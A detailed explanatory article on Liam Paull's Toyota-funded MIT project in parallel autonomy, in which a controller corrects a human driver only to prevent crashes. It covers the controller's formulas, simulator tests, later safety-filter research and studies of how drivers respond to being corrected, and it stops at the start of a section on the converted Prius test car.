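# Liam Paull's work at MIT on parallel autonomy: cars that correct the driver only to prevent a crash

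## The Toyota project at MIT and Paull's part in it

In parallel autonomy, a person drives a car while an automated system runs continuously and intervenes to prevent accidents. The roboticist Liam Paull led a project on parallel autonomy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from about 2015 to 2017, with money from Toyota.

Both of the project's main papers open with the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. In the simulated scene at the start of *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), the driver accelerates to cut in front of the oncoming cars. The software has a forecast of where those cars will be over the next few seconds and a measure of its uncertainty. The turn is too risky according to this forecast, so the car does not go, even though the driver is still trying to accelerate.

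Cars on sale at the time could already brake for an unexpected obstacle or keep to a lane, but the MIT team thought these aids too simple for the moments when drivers most need help. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model*, the longer journal version, that people usually handle nearly all driving well enough, but a deer on the road or a crash just ahead can overwhelm them. They cite US figures in which 31% of accidents involve a driver impaired by alcohol, 28% involve speeding and 11% come from distraction.

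The wider term for this kind of arrangement is shared control: a person's commands and a computer's commands jointly determine what a machine does. It was not new in 2017. Javier Alonso-Mora, the second author, had already worked on a wheelchair that stayed close to its user's commands while avoiding collisions, and other groups had tried shared control on an all-terrain vehicle and a research buggy. What the journal paper adds is a sorting of the ways in which a driver and an automated system can work together:

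- In **series autonomy** the person gives an order and the vehicle carries it out, as when a passenger names a destination. The authors put most self-driving work up to then under this heading.
- In **interleaved autonomy** the person and the system take turns at driving.
- In **parallel autonomy** the person drives and the system works at the same time, as a "guardian angel" in the background.

The parallel arrangement has two defining requirements. The commands that reach the car should stay as close to the driver's as safety allows, which is called minimal intervention, and the probability of a collision should stay below a set threshold. The phrase "guaranteed safety" also appears in the introductions of both papers. The formal problem doesn't support so strong a phrase, because a threshold leaves some risk, and the calculation of that risk depends on a forecast of what other drivers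 will do.

### The people and the money

Daniela Rus and Sertac Karaman describe the aim of their MIT project as "a collision-proof car" on its project page, *A Parallel Autonomy System*. They planned to fit a Toyota with sensors facing the road and the driver, write software that takes control in dangerous situations, and test it in simulation and on a closed course near MIT, moving over time to higher speeds and busier surroundings. The project continued an earlier one they had run with John Leonard, another MIT professor.

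The Toyota Research Institute (TRI), which Toyota set up in 2015 to work on robotics and automated driving, funded the project. TRI had a similar but not identical goal, a car incapable of causing a crash, though such a car could still be hit by another driver. The MIT papers carry a notice that their conclusions are the authors' and not Toyota's. Naser, Dorhout and colleagues also thank a Singapore–MIT research programme for funding in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, which describes the team's converted Toyota Prius. Three of them worked at the National University of Singapore.

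Paull completed his doctorate on planning for underwater vehicles at the University of New Brunswick in 2013, then joined Leonard's marine robotics group at MIT. In a Duckietown interview, *When rubber duckies meet the road* (2022), he recalls moving to Rus's lab in about 2015 to "lead an autonomous driving project". (Duckietown, which he helped found around the same time, teaches robotics with small self-driving robots.) *Liam Paull*, a biography from Mila, the Montréal AI institute of which he is a member, also describes him as the leader of the car project that TRI funded.

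The MIT page, by contrast, lists only the professors as heads of the project. They probably held the grant while Paull, a research scientist, ran the work day to day, though neither the biography nor the interview states this explicitly. He left MIT in or around 2017. The conference paper lists MIT as his only affiliation, and the journal version, dated October 2017, adds the Université de Montréal, where he is now an associate professor.

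Paull is third of five authors on both the conference paper and the journal paper, and seventh of thirteen on the 2017 paper about the test car. He is second of five, after Alexander Amini, on a 2018 paper about learning safe steering limits from camera images. The project's publication list also includes a 2020 paper on crossing junctions without a detailed map, with Paull seventh of eight, but that paper is about cars that drive themselves. In robotics the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually heads the lab, so it is hard to tell from Paull's middle positions which ideas were his. In the interview he talks about taking the job but not about why a car should guard its driver, so the reasoning has to come from the joint papers and from Toyota's staff.

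### Why guard the driver?

The obvious alternative in 2017 was to automate most of the driving and keep a person in reserve. Naser and colleagues argue against this because people are good at active control but poor at monitoring, and once a system works fairly reliably, its user starts to assume that it always will. They cite Google's decision to give up on cars that hand over to a person when things get difficult, and the first fatal crash involving Tesla's system, which they attribute to a complacent driver.

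Gill Pratt, then head of TRI, explained the psychology behind this in a speech, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). Radar operators in the Second World War became less effective over a shift, even when they kept their eyes on the task. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the effect with a clock whose only hand occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. The longer people watched, the worse they became at noticing the jumps. Handing control to a distracted driver is harder still. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 100 feet a second, so the system has to detect trouble some 1,500 feet ahead to give someone fifteen seconds to put down a book.

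Better software may not solve the problem. Pratt argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* that in some ways the worst case is a car that needs its driver to take over once in 200,000 miles. Someone who changes cars every 100,000 miles may never have to take over, and will be unprepared if it happens.

Watching a road is more interesting than watching a clock, and Pratt acknowledged that some mild secondary tasks may keep people alert. Long-haul truck drivers have good safety records, and he wondered whether chatting on the radio was part of the reason, though he said experts disagreed about this. So the laboratory result supports the general worry about monitoring, but it doesn't show how bad the problem will be in any particular car.

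In parallel autonomy, the person drives while the computer, which does not get bored, keeps watch. Ryan Eustice, who ran automated driving at TRI, said in MIT News' *On a mission to build the uncrashable car* that people are normally expected to watch the AI, but that his team wanted the AI to guard the human.

Pratt also expected it to take decades before a significant part of the US car fleet could drive itself, and people would go on dying in the meantime. Eustice told MIT Technology Review, for *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, that Toyota saw a chance to deploy a guardian "sooner and more widely" than driverless cars, because it would fit into an ordinary car and would not rely on hyper-detailed maps. He declined to say how soon. Doing without such maps was a hope for the product, though, and MIT's prototype found its position on a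 map that the team had recorded on an earlier drive.

Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, supported the claim with arithmetic in the same article. If the driver notices 99% of hazards and the software also notices 99%, together they miss only 1% of 1%, so they catch 99.99%. Building two fairly good detectors is much easier than building one nearly perfect one.

The calculation is right only if the driver and the software fail independently. Both can miss a hazard in fog, or a child hidden behind a parked van. If the software misses half of the hazards that the driver misses, together they catch 99.5%, which is better than the driver alone but well short of 99.99%. Drivers may also relax because the car is watching. If they then notice only 90% of hazards, the figure falls to 99.9% even if the failures stay independent. Over-trust was Toyota's own objection to partial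 automation, and it is still a risk when the car supervises the driver instead of the reverse. Eustice's reply, in Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, was that "we imagine really keeping the driver engaged all the time". This is a design goal, and showing that drivers do stay engaged would take a study of people living with such a car for months.

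Shladover also worried that a false intervention, in which the system corrects a driver who was already driving safely, would damage trust and could cause new kinds of accident. Naser and colleagues offer the partial answer that a system can do nothing when it is uncertain, and should then be no worse than the driver alone. This does not protect against a system that makes a wrong correction with high confidence.

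### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota called the two approaches Guardian, which protects a person who is driving, and Chauffeur, which does the driving instead. Pratt said in a 2017 speech that the two use basically the same perception and planning software, but that Chauffeur acts throughout an autonomous drive, while Guardian acts only when it anticipates or identifies an incident. Guardian might first warn the driver with lights and sounds, and then influence or take over speed and steering.

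Eustice used the term "parallel autonomy" for Guardian in 2018, but Guardian differed from the MIT controller. The controller that Schwarting and colleagues describe is always active, makes small early corrections, and works from the driver's steering and acceleration. Toyota's 2017 trials used cameras inside the car to follow the driver's head and gaze. They tested only whether the software could recognize hazards and detect whether the driver had seen them, and the software did not yet act.

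The idea then shifted to "blended envelope control," which Toyota Research Institute (2019) promoted as combining the best input from person and machine, on the model of a fighter jet. Pratt (2019) added that Guardian could run beside a self-driving system as a second check on it. Toyota (2022) still described Guardian as the nearer-term of its two lines of research. MIT MechE's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* reports a talk that year in which Leonard, by then on leave at TRI, showed a Guardian that takes over from an inattentive driver and later offers to return control. In the journal paper's terms, that looks more like interleaved autonomy than parallel autonomy.

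No Toyota on sale in late 2026 appears to carry a feature called Guardian. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency braking as early forms of it, and by that loose standard most new Toyotas have some form of it. The research continues under Avinash Balachandran, who oversees driving research at the Toyota Research Institute and stands for "human amplification, not human replacement", according to the institute's *Dr. Avinash Balachandran*. In MOVEMNT's *Human centred AI and the importance of a user led autonomous approach* (2026), he argues for assistance on roads that driverless services do not reach.

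Those services have meanwhile grown quickly. In March 2026 Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-car company, counted 300 million kilometres with no human driver. In late October it announced that within a week it would enlarge its service areas in five US cities, including Los Angeles and Nashville, by a total of almost 250 square miles. Toyota reached a preliminary agreement with Waymo in April 2025. On October 30, 2026, it announced that the two companies will start testing a driverless fleet of Toyota's bZ4X electric cars in Japan in 2027, with the United Kingdom and other markets to follow (Toyota, 2026).

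Driverless taxis reached the public before a full Guardian did, so Eustice was wrong about "sooner." He could still be right about "more widely," because the taxis run only in certain areas, as he and his rivals had predicted, and people still drive elsewhere.

The argument about monitoring holds up better, since a driverless taxi has no driver who must stay alert. It applies fully to what Toyota plans for private buyers. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* reports an August 2026 roadmap under which drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads while AI makes the driving decisions. Toyota calls this "Level 2++", and TNW's *Toyota’s FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable* notes that the driver remains in charge throughout. European rules for such systems require the driver to monitor the road permanently, which Naser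 and colleagues thought people could not do well. Toyota also plans a guardrail layer that uses limits set in advance by people to block unexpected behaviour by the neural network. Because that layer checks the computer's driving rather than the person's, it is closer to the second use Pratt proposed for Guardian in 2019 than to the MIT papers.

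## How the controller combines the driver's input with safety limits

The MIT controller uses model predictive control. It plans several seconds ahead with a model of the car, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. It plans the later steps to check that the first one leaves a safe way to continue.

Schwarting and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats ten times a second:

1. The software measures the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle, and reads the steering and acceleration that the driver is asking for.
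2. It predicts where each nearby vehicle will be, assuming that vehicles follow their lanes, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It draws an ellipse around each predicted position, which the car must stay out of.
4. It searches for the commands with the lowest cost, a number the planner tries to make small. It considers only plans that satisfy every constraint, a condition that holds whatever the cost.
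5. It sends the first command to the car and starts again.

The planning horizon, or how far ahead each plan reaches, is about nine seconds. To limit the computing this takes, the team made the first ten steps 0.1 seconds long and the other forty 0.2 seconds. With four other vehicles nearby, each step has 36 constraints, and the solver computes 394 numbers in all.

The model of the car is simple. It has one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel, neither of which skids, and a cap on speed multiplied by turning rate keeps the car from cornering too fast for that assumption. A second model includes tyre slip and the shift of weight between the axles. The team used it only where nothing else was moving, because in traffic the solver sometimes found no plan with it. (The converted Prius ran a simpler controller than either version.)

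### Earlier ways of sharing control

One older approach was to compute every state from which a crash is unavoidable and keep the car out of that set. Schwarting and colleagues object that the set is hard to compute outside simple scenes. These systems also tend to do nothing until the car reaches the edge of the set, and then replace the driver's command with their own.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) calls this a "last-resort" filter and compares it with one that makes smooth, minimal corrections. In a study of 83 people in a racing simulator, drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the smooth filter, which was at least as robust. But a smooth filter generally starts to act before it strictly has to, so the driver loses some freedom near the limit. The smooth filter in the study learned from simulated driving and works differently from the MIT planner, so the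 result supports gradual correction in general rather than the 2017 design specifically.

Schwarting and colleagues describe two other systems that corrected only the steering. The one by Gao and colleagues (2014) avoided only stationary obstacles and looked less than 1.5 seconds ahead, and the one by Erlien and colleagues supplied safe steering at constant speed. Both would be little help to a driver who pulls out in front of oncoming traffic and needs to brake.

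Controlling speed as well as steering makes the mathematical problem harder to solve. Some steering-only methods lead to a convex problem, in which any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. The MIT problem is not convex, so the solver may return a path that passes an obstacle on the left when passing on the right would have been closer to what the driver wanted. Nobody can say in advance how long the solver will take.

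### The two costs

The first cost measures how far the car's command is from the driver's. With the weights in the journal paper it comes to

Jₕ = (difference in acceleration)² + 2 × (difference in steering angle)²

with acceleration in metres per second squared and the angle of the front wheels in radians. What counts as minimal intervention therefore depends on how one trades steering against braking. Braking by an extra 1 m/s² adds 1 to the cost. Turning the wheels by an extra 0.1 radians, about six degrees, adds only 0.02, although at 10 metres a second that is a sharp swerve. Drivers might well rank the two the other way round.

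The second cost, Jₜ, measures the quality of the driving regardless of what the driver is doing. It rises with the square of the distance from the lane centre, and with harsh commands and fast turning. It falls as speed along the road increases. Without Jₕ, the planner would drive the car itself, and Schwarting and colleagues note that their method also works for fully autonomous vehicles.

The planner adds the two costs with weights that depend on t, the time from now to the step in question:

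J = βω(t)Jₕ + (1 − ω(t))Jₜ, where ω(t) = exp(−αt)

The team chose α so that ω falls to 0.1 after half a second, which makes α about 4.6 per second. In the journal paper β is 500, so the weight on the driver's command is 500 at the start of the plan, 50 after half a second and 5 after one second. Over the same second, the weight on the second cost rises from zero to nearly 1. The two weights are equal at about 1.35 seconds, though the costs themselves may not be, because they measure different things. Even so, the driver's present command matters only briefly in a nine-second plan.

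Shia and colleagues had used a model of the driver to predict the next few seconds of steering. The MIT planner does not predict the driver's intentions. It assumes that the driver will hold the present command, and gives that assumption less weight the further ahead it plans. If the driver is about to change lanes, the plan may wrongly show the car staying in its lane after the first second. This error does little harm because the car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan, and once the driver turns the wheel, the next plan uses the new angle.

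### Nudging

The car may not do exactly what the driver asks, even when nothing dangerous is near. The planner adds up penalties over the whole planning horizon, so it can depart slightly from the driver's command now to avoid a larger penalty later. This produces nudging, in which the car makes small early corrections towards the lane centre before it reaches any constraint.

Schwarting and colleagues wanted this because abrupt interventions can startle a driver, while a gentle one may alert the driver and make a harsh one unnecessary. The second cost also helps the solver find a solution. The researchers cite an earlier study of shared control in which drivers approved of a surprisingly high amount of intervention as long as they got where they wanted to go.

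The cost that pulls the car towards the centre of the lane does not fit the conference paper's stated aim that "we only apply autonomous control when necessary". Someone who keeps to one side of the lane to see past a lorry is driving safely, but the cost still pulls the car back. Strictly speaking, this is a false intervention, though with β at 500 it should usually be faint. Paull and his colleagues expect the driver to perceive the system as inactive unless a safety constraint applies. At the end of the journal paper, they also acknowledge that a system could avoid intervening at all with a good driver, and they leave the comparison to future work.

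### Road edges and other vehicles

The road constraint keeps the centre of the car a minimum distance from each edge of the road. This distance depends on the car's angle to the road, because a car at an angle takes up more width. With the dimensions in the journal paper (1.76 metres wide, rear axle 1.5 metres behind the centre of gravity), the distance is 0.88 metres when the car points straight ahead and about 1.13 metres when it is ten degrees off. The planner can treat roadworks and other stationary obstacles as part of the edge.

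Other road users are harder to account for because they move and their future positions are uncertain. The planner covers its own car with four discs and surrounds every other vehicle with an ellipse. It sizes each ellipse by adding that vehicle's dimensions, the radius of a disc and a margin for uncertainty. The centre of every disc must stay outside all the ellipses.

The margin along the length of the other vehicle is

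σ₁ × √(−2 ln(2πp σ₁σ₂))

where σ₁ is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted position lengthwise, σ₂ is the spread sideways, and p is what the papers call the accepted probability of collision. The sideways margin has σ₂ in front of the root instead of σ₁.

The formula does not always give larger ellipses as uncertainty grows, although Schwarting and colleagues describe them that way. The table below is calculated from the formula, not taken from the papers, using illustrative values of 0.05 for p and 0.5 metres for the sideways spread. For comparison, the last column gives the margin of an ellipse that contains the vehicle's true position with 95% probability.

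| Lengthwise spread | Lengthwise margin | Sideways margin | Lengthwise margin of a 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.9 m | 1.0 m | 2.4 m |
| 4 m | 3.9 m | 0.5 m | 9.8 m |
| 6 m | 2.1 m | 0.2 m | 14.7 m |

The lengthwise margin grows until the spread reaches about 3.9 metres, then shrinks. Beyond about 6.4 metres, the formula has no solution. So the planner could leave less room around a car whose position is very uncertain than around one whose position is fairly certain.

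This happens because p is a probability density in the formula, measured per square metre, rather than a probability. The ellipse encloses the area where the density is above p. As uncertainty grows, the same total probability spreads over a larger area, so the density falls and the area where it exceeds p eventually shrinks.

The journal version limits the spread in both directions, while the conference version limits only the sideways spread. A low enough limit would prevent the margin from shrinking. Neither paper gives the value of p or of the limit, so it is unclear whether the simulations ever reached the range where the margin shrinks.

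Even if p were a true probability, the threshold would apply to each vehicle separately. If the car had an independent 5% chance of colliding with each of four vehicles, its chance of hitting at least one would be about 19%.

Brito, Floor and colleagues (2020), including Alonso-Mora, the second author of the 2017 papers, found another fault in the ellipses. In *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Collision Avoidance in Unstructured Dynamic Environments*, they cite the journal paper as an example of adding a disc's radius to both half-axes of an ellipse, and write that "this assumption is not correct and collisions can still occur". The enlarged ellipse is slightly too small at the diagonals, because the area that the disc's centre must avoid is not itself an ellipse.

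The error is small for ordinary sizes, about 8 centimetres for an ellipse with half-axes of 4 and 1.5 metres and a disc of 1 metre. The discs also stick out beyond the bodywork, which offsets some of the error. Brito and colleagues replace the sum with a formula for the smallest enlargement that covers the whole area. This corrects the step with the discs but does not affect the use of p as a density.

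### What the guarantee requires

According to the journal paper, its "guaranteed safety" depends on three conditions. The planner must have information about the road, the stationary obstacles and the other vehicles, its predictions of those vehicles must be accurate to within the stated uncertainty, and the solver must find a plan. If all three hold, the car avoids collisions and stays on the road until the end of the planning horizon, subject to the faults in the ellipses.

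Schwarting and colleagues say they cannot always guarantee the last condition, because they do not prove recursive feasibility. Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. Without it, a car can follow one safe plan after another into a position where no safe plan exists.

For stationary obstacles, the long horizon makes this unlikely. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 6 m/s² stops in five seconds, so it can still stop for an obstacle that first appears at the far end of a nine-second plan. A sudden change in the forecast is more dangerous. If the planner predicts that a lorry will keep moving but the lorry brakes hard, the old plan may end in a crash, and there may be no safe plan to replace it.

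The journal paper leaves open what the car should do when the solver finds no plan. The small indoor robot that Brito and colleagues tested slows down in that case, and they report that it usually recovers within a few cycles. Slowing down is sensible at walking pace in a corridor, but it may make things worse for a car halfway across a junction.

### Later remedies

The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a state from which the robot can remain safe indefinitely, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains. The next plan can then reuse the rest of the current one and add a step that ends in such a state, so a plan always exists.

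Controllers with this restriction, called predictive safety filters, appeared soon after the MIT papers. The one in *Chronos and CRS* (2022), a paper about miniature robot cars, solves almost the same kind of problem as the MIT planner. The filter keeps the first command as close as possible to the desired one, subject to a model of the car and a set of constraints. The important difference is the extra constraint on the final state. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) had already used such a filter to assist a person steering by joystick.

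On a public road, it is less obvious which states are permanently safe. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) requires each plan to end in a state from which the car could still brake to a stop without a collision. Requiring every plan to end at a standstill would make the car very slow. If the solver found no better plan, the car could follow the previous one and then brake.

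Whether that stop is free of collisions depends on what other road users do. The system in *SanDRA* (2025) computes emergency manoeuvres alongside its main plan, and its guarantee covers anything other road users might do within the assumed traffic rules. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contains a proof of recursive feasibility, which holds only if other drivers do not act in an excessively irrational or deliberately hostile way beyond the horizon. Both methods are for self-driving cars, but the same difficulty arises when a person is driving. The proofs remove doubt about the solver, but they still depend on assumptions about behaviour that a drunk driver can break.

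The MIT team's own example, a left turn across traffic, was still a research problem in 2026. The controller in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) recalculates the safe states for such a turn whenever an oncoming car changes speed enough to matter. However, it penalizes leaving those states instead of forbidding it, so it has no formal guarantee either.

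The closest successor in shared control is *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, by Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025). They calculate in advance a set of states from which some command always keeps the machine safe, even under limited disturbances. While the machine is running, the controller only has to find the command nearest to the user's that keeps the next state inside the set, which takes about two milliseconds. This gives both recursive feasibility and minimal intervention.

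So far the method works only for machines with known, linear dynamics and obstacles that don't move. In the study, 66 people steered a dot through a maze on a screen. With the aid, they had no collisions and finished faster. But one participant said it led them to choose "more aggressive" routes, and people who used the aid first were slower when they later steered without it. Both findings fit the worry that drivers will come to rely on a car that protects them.

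Toyota's researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate which states are still safe. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, argue that filters that account only for the present can intervene abruptly and too late. They trained their filter on trajectories that barely stay on the track, so it accounts for the next few seconds without computing a plan. It runs in about three milliseconds.

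In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a related filter on a full-size electric car. A professional driver deliberately tried to leave a marked course, but the car's centre of gravity stayed inside it in every session. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way from the driver.

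This is strong evidence that such a filter can work on a real car, but not proof. Sahin and colleagues call their safety estimate uncertified because a network only approximates the true set of safe states. The filter also needs an accurate estimate of how slippery the surface is. In simulation, the car left the course in 73% of trials when the filter used a friction coefficient of 0.92 but the true value was 0.72. The filter is designed only to keep the car on the track, so it could not determine whether a driver has time to turn left in front of an oncoming car.

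## Driving-simulator tests of the controller

Schwarting and colleagues tested the controller in a driving simulator. A person drove with a physical steering wheel and pedals, and the software took the driver's intended steering angle and acceleration from them. The planner then computed commands for a simulated car in simulated traffic.

The simulator supplied the road edges, the positions of the other vehicles and the forecasts of where they would go. The tests therefore cover the planner but not perception, one of the hardest parts of automated driving. Neither paper reports a test in which another vehicle did something very unlikely under the forecasts, such as swerving out of its lane.

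The largest test used a left turn across traffic. The team randomly generated the starting positions and speeds of the other vehicles and deliberately fed the controller unsafe driver commands. In the conference paper, Schwarting and colleagues report 50 of these scenarios without a collision and add that the controller caused no crashes itself. In the journal version, they report 100, also without a collision.

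These are good results, but the samples are small. If the scenarios are independent, no collisions in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and no collisions in 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. Neither figure applies to ordinary left turns, because most drivers are not trying to crash.

The team says the unsafe commands would have led to crashes without the controller, but reports no runs with it switched off or with a simpler aid, such as automatic emergency braking. So the tests can't show how many of the crashes only a nine-second plan could have prevented.

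### One left turn, two drivers

Both papers describe two runs of about 20 seconds in detail, one with an aggressive driver and one with a calm driver. Each driver turns left across traffic, merges and then tries to overtake. The aggressive driver gets into trouble four times:

1. Before the junction, the driver nearly hits the right edge of the road. The controller steers the other way.
2. The driver accelerates into the junction while other vehicles are passing. The controller brings the car to a full stop, then lets the driver merge when a large enough gap appears.
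3. The driver comes up fast behind another vehicle and keeps accelerating. The controller brakes gradually and then as hard as it can. It allows the driver to overtake once the oncoming traffic has passed.
4. The driver tries to steer off the right side of the road, and the controller keeps the car on it.

The calm driver makes two mistakes in the same scenario, braking too little at the second point and not steering back enough during a lane change at the fourth. The controller then nudges the car away from the left edge of the road. Schwarting and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the simulator, which lacks the feedback of a real car.

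The calm driver also waits at the junction longer than safety requires, and the controller leaves the car where it is. This is a useful check on the design because the planner's cost function rewards progress along the road, and a badly weighted version might have pushed the car forward while the driver was still looking.

### Measuring the intervention

The journal paper adds a measure of how far the car's commands depart from the driver's:

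Intervention = 50% × (|difference in acceleration| / 2aₘₐₓ + |difference in steering angle| / 2δₘₐₓ)

Here aₘₐₓ is the maximum acceleration and δₘₐₓ the maximum steering angle. If the driver accelerates fully while the controller brakes fully and leaves the driver's steering unchanged, the difference in acceleration is 2aₘₐₓ, assuming braking and acceleration have the same maximum. The first fraction is then 1, the second is 0, and the intervention is 50%. It would reach 100% only if the controller also steered fully left while the driver steered fully right, or the reverse.

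For the aggressive driver, Schwarting and colleagues report a maximum of 71% and an average of 23%. For the calm driver, the figures are 16% and 3%. Pedals and steering can each contribute at most 50 points, so the controller must have been overriding both when the aggressive driver's figure reached 71%. At that point, the controller's steering must have differed from the driver's by at least 42% of the full range.

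The calm driver's maximum of 16% is also larger than it seems. If all of it was steering, the car's steering angle differed from the driver's by about a third of the range between full left and full right. Schwarting and colleagues describe the correction near the left edge as slight nudging, but a driver might find it stronger than that.

The contrast between the two drivers supports the claim that the controller intervenes less when the driver drives better. But there was only one driver of each kind, and the measure records how much the controller intervened, not how much it needed to. To show that the intervention was minimal, the team would have had to compare it with the smallest correction that would have prevented each crash. The planner also doesn't minimize this score, because its cost function weights steering and braking differently than the score does.

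### Uncertain traffic, sharp bends and snow

In another comparison, the planner ignores uncertainty about where other vehicles will go and plans to merge in front of an oncoming vehicle. When it accounts for that uncertainty, the other vehicle's ellipse grows over the nine seconds and the planner holds the car back.

These are plans rather than completed drives. Schwarting and colleagues point out that the car would behave less cautiously in practice, because it replans ten times a second based on where the other vehicles have actually gone. The comparison shows that uncertainty affects the plan but does not measure how many crashes the extra caution prevents.

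The conference paper also includes a sharp left turn on a race track. If the driver's steering and acceleration stayed the same, the car would soon leave the road. The planner slows the car enough to keep its turning rate below 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, then accelerates out of the bend. Steering alone would not have been enough, so the example is good evidence for controlling speed as well.

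The journal version repeats the turn on snow with the more detailed model of the car, which includes tyre slip. The peak friction coefficient is 0.3, roughly a third of the usual value on dry tarmac. The planner again brakes before the bend and accelerates out of it, keeping the forces on both axles within the limit.

A real car would have to estimate the friction, but the snow test uses one fixed set of tyre values and does not show what happens if they are wrong. Such errors could matter a great deal, as they did for the filter that Sahin and colleagues later tested in simulation.

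In the last scenario, an obstacle such as a stationary deer suddenly appears in the car's path on the same snowy track. The planner steers sharply left around it and keeps accelerating until it has to brake for the next bend. Schwarting and colleagues explain that the planner's objective doesn't reward slowing down near obstacles. The planned path must stay outside the ellipse, but there is no added penalty for passing close to it at high speed.

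Passing close to a deer at speed satisfies the constraints, but a careful driver would not do it, because the deer may run and the tyres may have less grip than the model assumes. An obvious addition would be a penalty for passing close to things at speed, though it would also make the controller intervene more often.

### Solving times and failures

The solver has to finish within 100 milliseconds to plan ten times a second. It did so in all the reported runs, apart from the failures described below.

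| | Conference paper | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel Core i5 (laptop) | AMD Ryzen 7, one core |
| Simple model, no other vehicles | under 30 ms | under 20 ms |
| Simple model, hardest traffic scenes | up to 65 ms | up to 50 ms |
| Detailed tyre model, nothing else moving | not tested | up to nearly 75 ms |

The hardest scenes required the car to squeeze into a tight gap while the planner also calculated whether the car could overtake afterwards. The two papers used different processors, so the shorter times in the journal version may be due more to the hardware than to the method.

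Schwarting and colleagues do not say how often the solver failed to find a plan when it used the detailed tyre model in moving traffic. They left that combination out of the other tests, so the results do not cover a left turn across traffic on a snowy road, where a driver might badly need help.

### How people respond to being corrected

Schwarting and colleagues used the simulator to test the controller, but did not measure how ordinary people react to it. They rely instead on the earlier finding that drivers accept a lot of intervention if it serves their own goals. They cite the explanation that people do not perceive such help as intervention.

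In *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*, Sterling Anderson (2013) of MIT had 20 people drive an unmanned vehicle by remote control around an outdoor obstacle course. Over 1,200 trials, the shared controller raised speed by 26% and cut collisions by 78%. The drivers' confidence rose by 44% and their sense of control by 12%, even though the software took an average of almost 43% of the available control.

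People felt more in control when the software left them less control. But these drivers were not inside the vehicle, and they were trying to do what the software was designed to do, which was to get round the course without hitting anything. The aggressive driver at the junction, by contrast, wants to go immediately, but the controller stops the car.

The more recent maze experiment by Chaubey and colleagues had a similar result to Anderson's. Participants agreed more with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when the software was correcting their commands than when it wasn't. They also found the task less demanding and less frustrating with the corrections. Again, though, the corrections helped them do what they were already trying to do.

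*Safety with Agency*, a racing study by Oh and colleagues, is a better test of how a correction should feel. Drivers felt more in control with a smooth filter than with one that acted only at the last moment. The smooth filter intervened more often, during 30% of the driving time compared with 20%, but changed the driver's commands about 40% less on average. Drivers who had it did not rate their control significantly differently from people who drove without help, although a study with 25 to 29 people in each group could miss a modest difference.

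Oh and colleagues also warn that long-term users of the filter may depend on it too much and fail to improve their own driving. Drivers in the study had the filter for only ten minutes, which is too short to show whether this happens.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorized steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h while the driver and the software shared the steering. In every automated run, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

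The more the driver and the software pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between driving data and people's ratings, and this was the only one the data confirmed. The result (p = 0.001) survives a correction for 15 tests, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. In written answers, people said that forces against their intention reduced their sense of control, and that gentle guidance that matched their intention increased it.

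When driver and software steered together, more conflict between them was associated with higher ratings of control. George and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. One possible reason is that people who push back and win feel in charge. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from a university community, so the whole study is preliminary evidence.

In this study the software, not the driver, was wrong, whereas a parallel-autonomy system should mostly act when the driver is wrong. The study is therefore most informative about false interventions, and it suggests that drivers would notice and resent a strong one. A driver who is making a mistake may react in much the same way, since the correction feels wrong to them too.

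In the MIT simulator, the driver could hold the steering wheel at one angle while the car's front wheels took another. In most cars a shaft connects the two, so a correction would turn the steering wheel in the driver's hands, and a driver with a firm grip might resist it. In such a car, the 71% intervention for the aggressive driver could lead to the driver pulling against the controller, which the MIT tests could not detect.

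None of these studies tests the central event in the MIT example, when a driver presses the accelerator and the car stays where it is. An experiment could keep drivers from entering gaps in traffic that are too small, and occasionally gaps they could have taken safely, to see whether they wait, press harder or ask to switch the system off.

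## Tests on a converted Prius

The simulator gave the planner every vehicle's position, but on a real road the software has to work out those positions from sensor data and then act through the car's steering and brakes. The MIT team's test car was a 2015 Toyota Prius V. The published tests on it used a basic controller from 2017 and a 2018 method that learns steering limits from camera images, both simpler than the nine-second planner.

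### Reading and replacing the driver's signals

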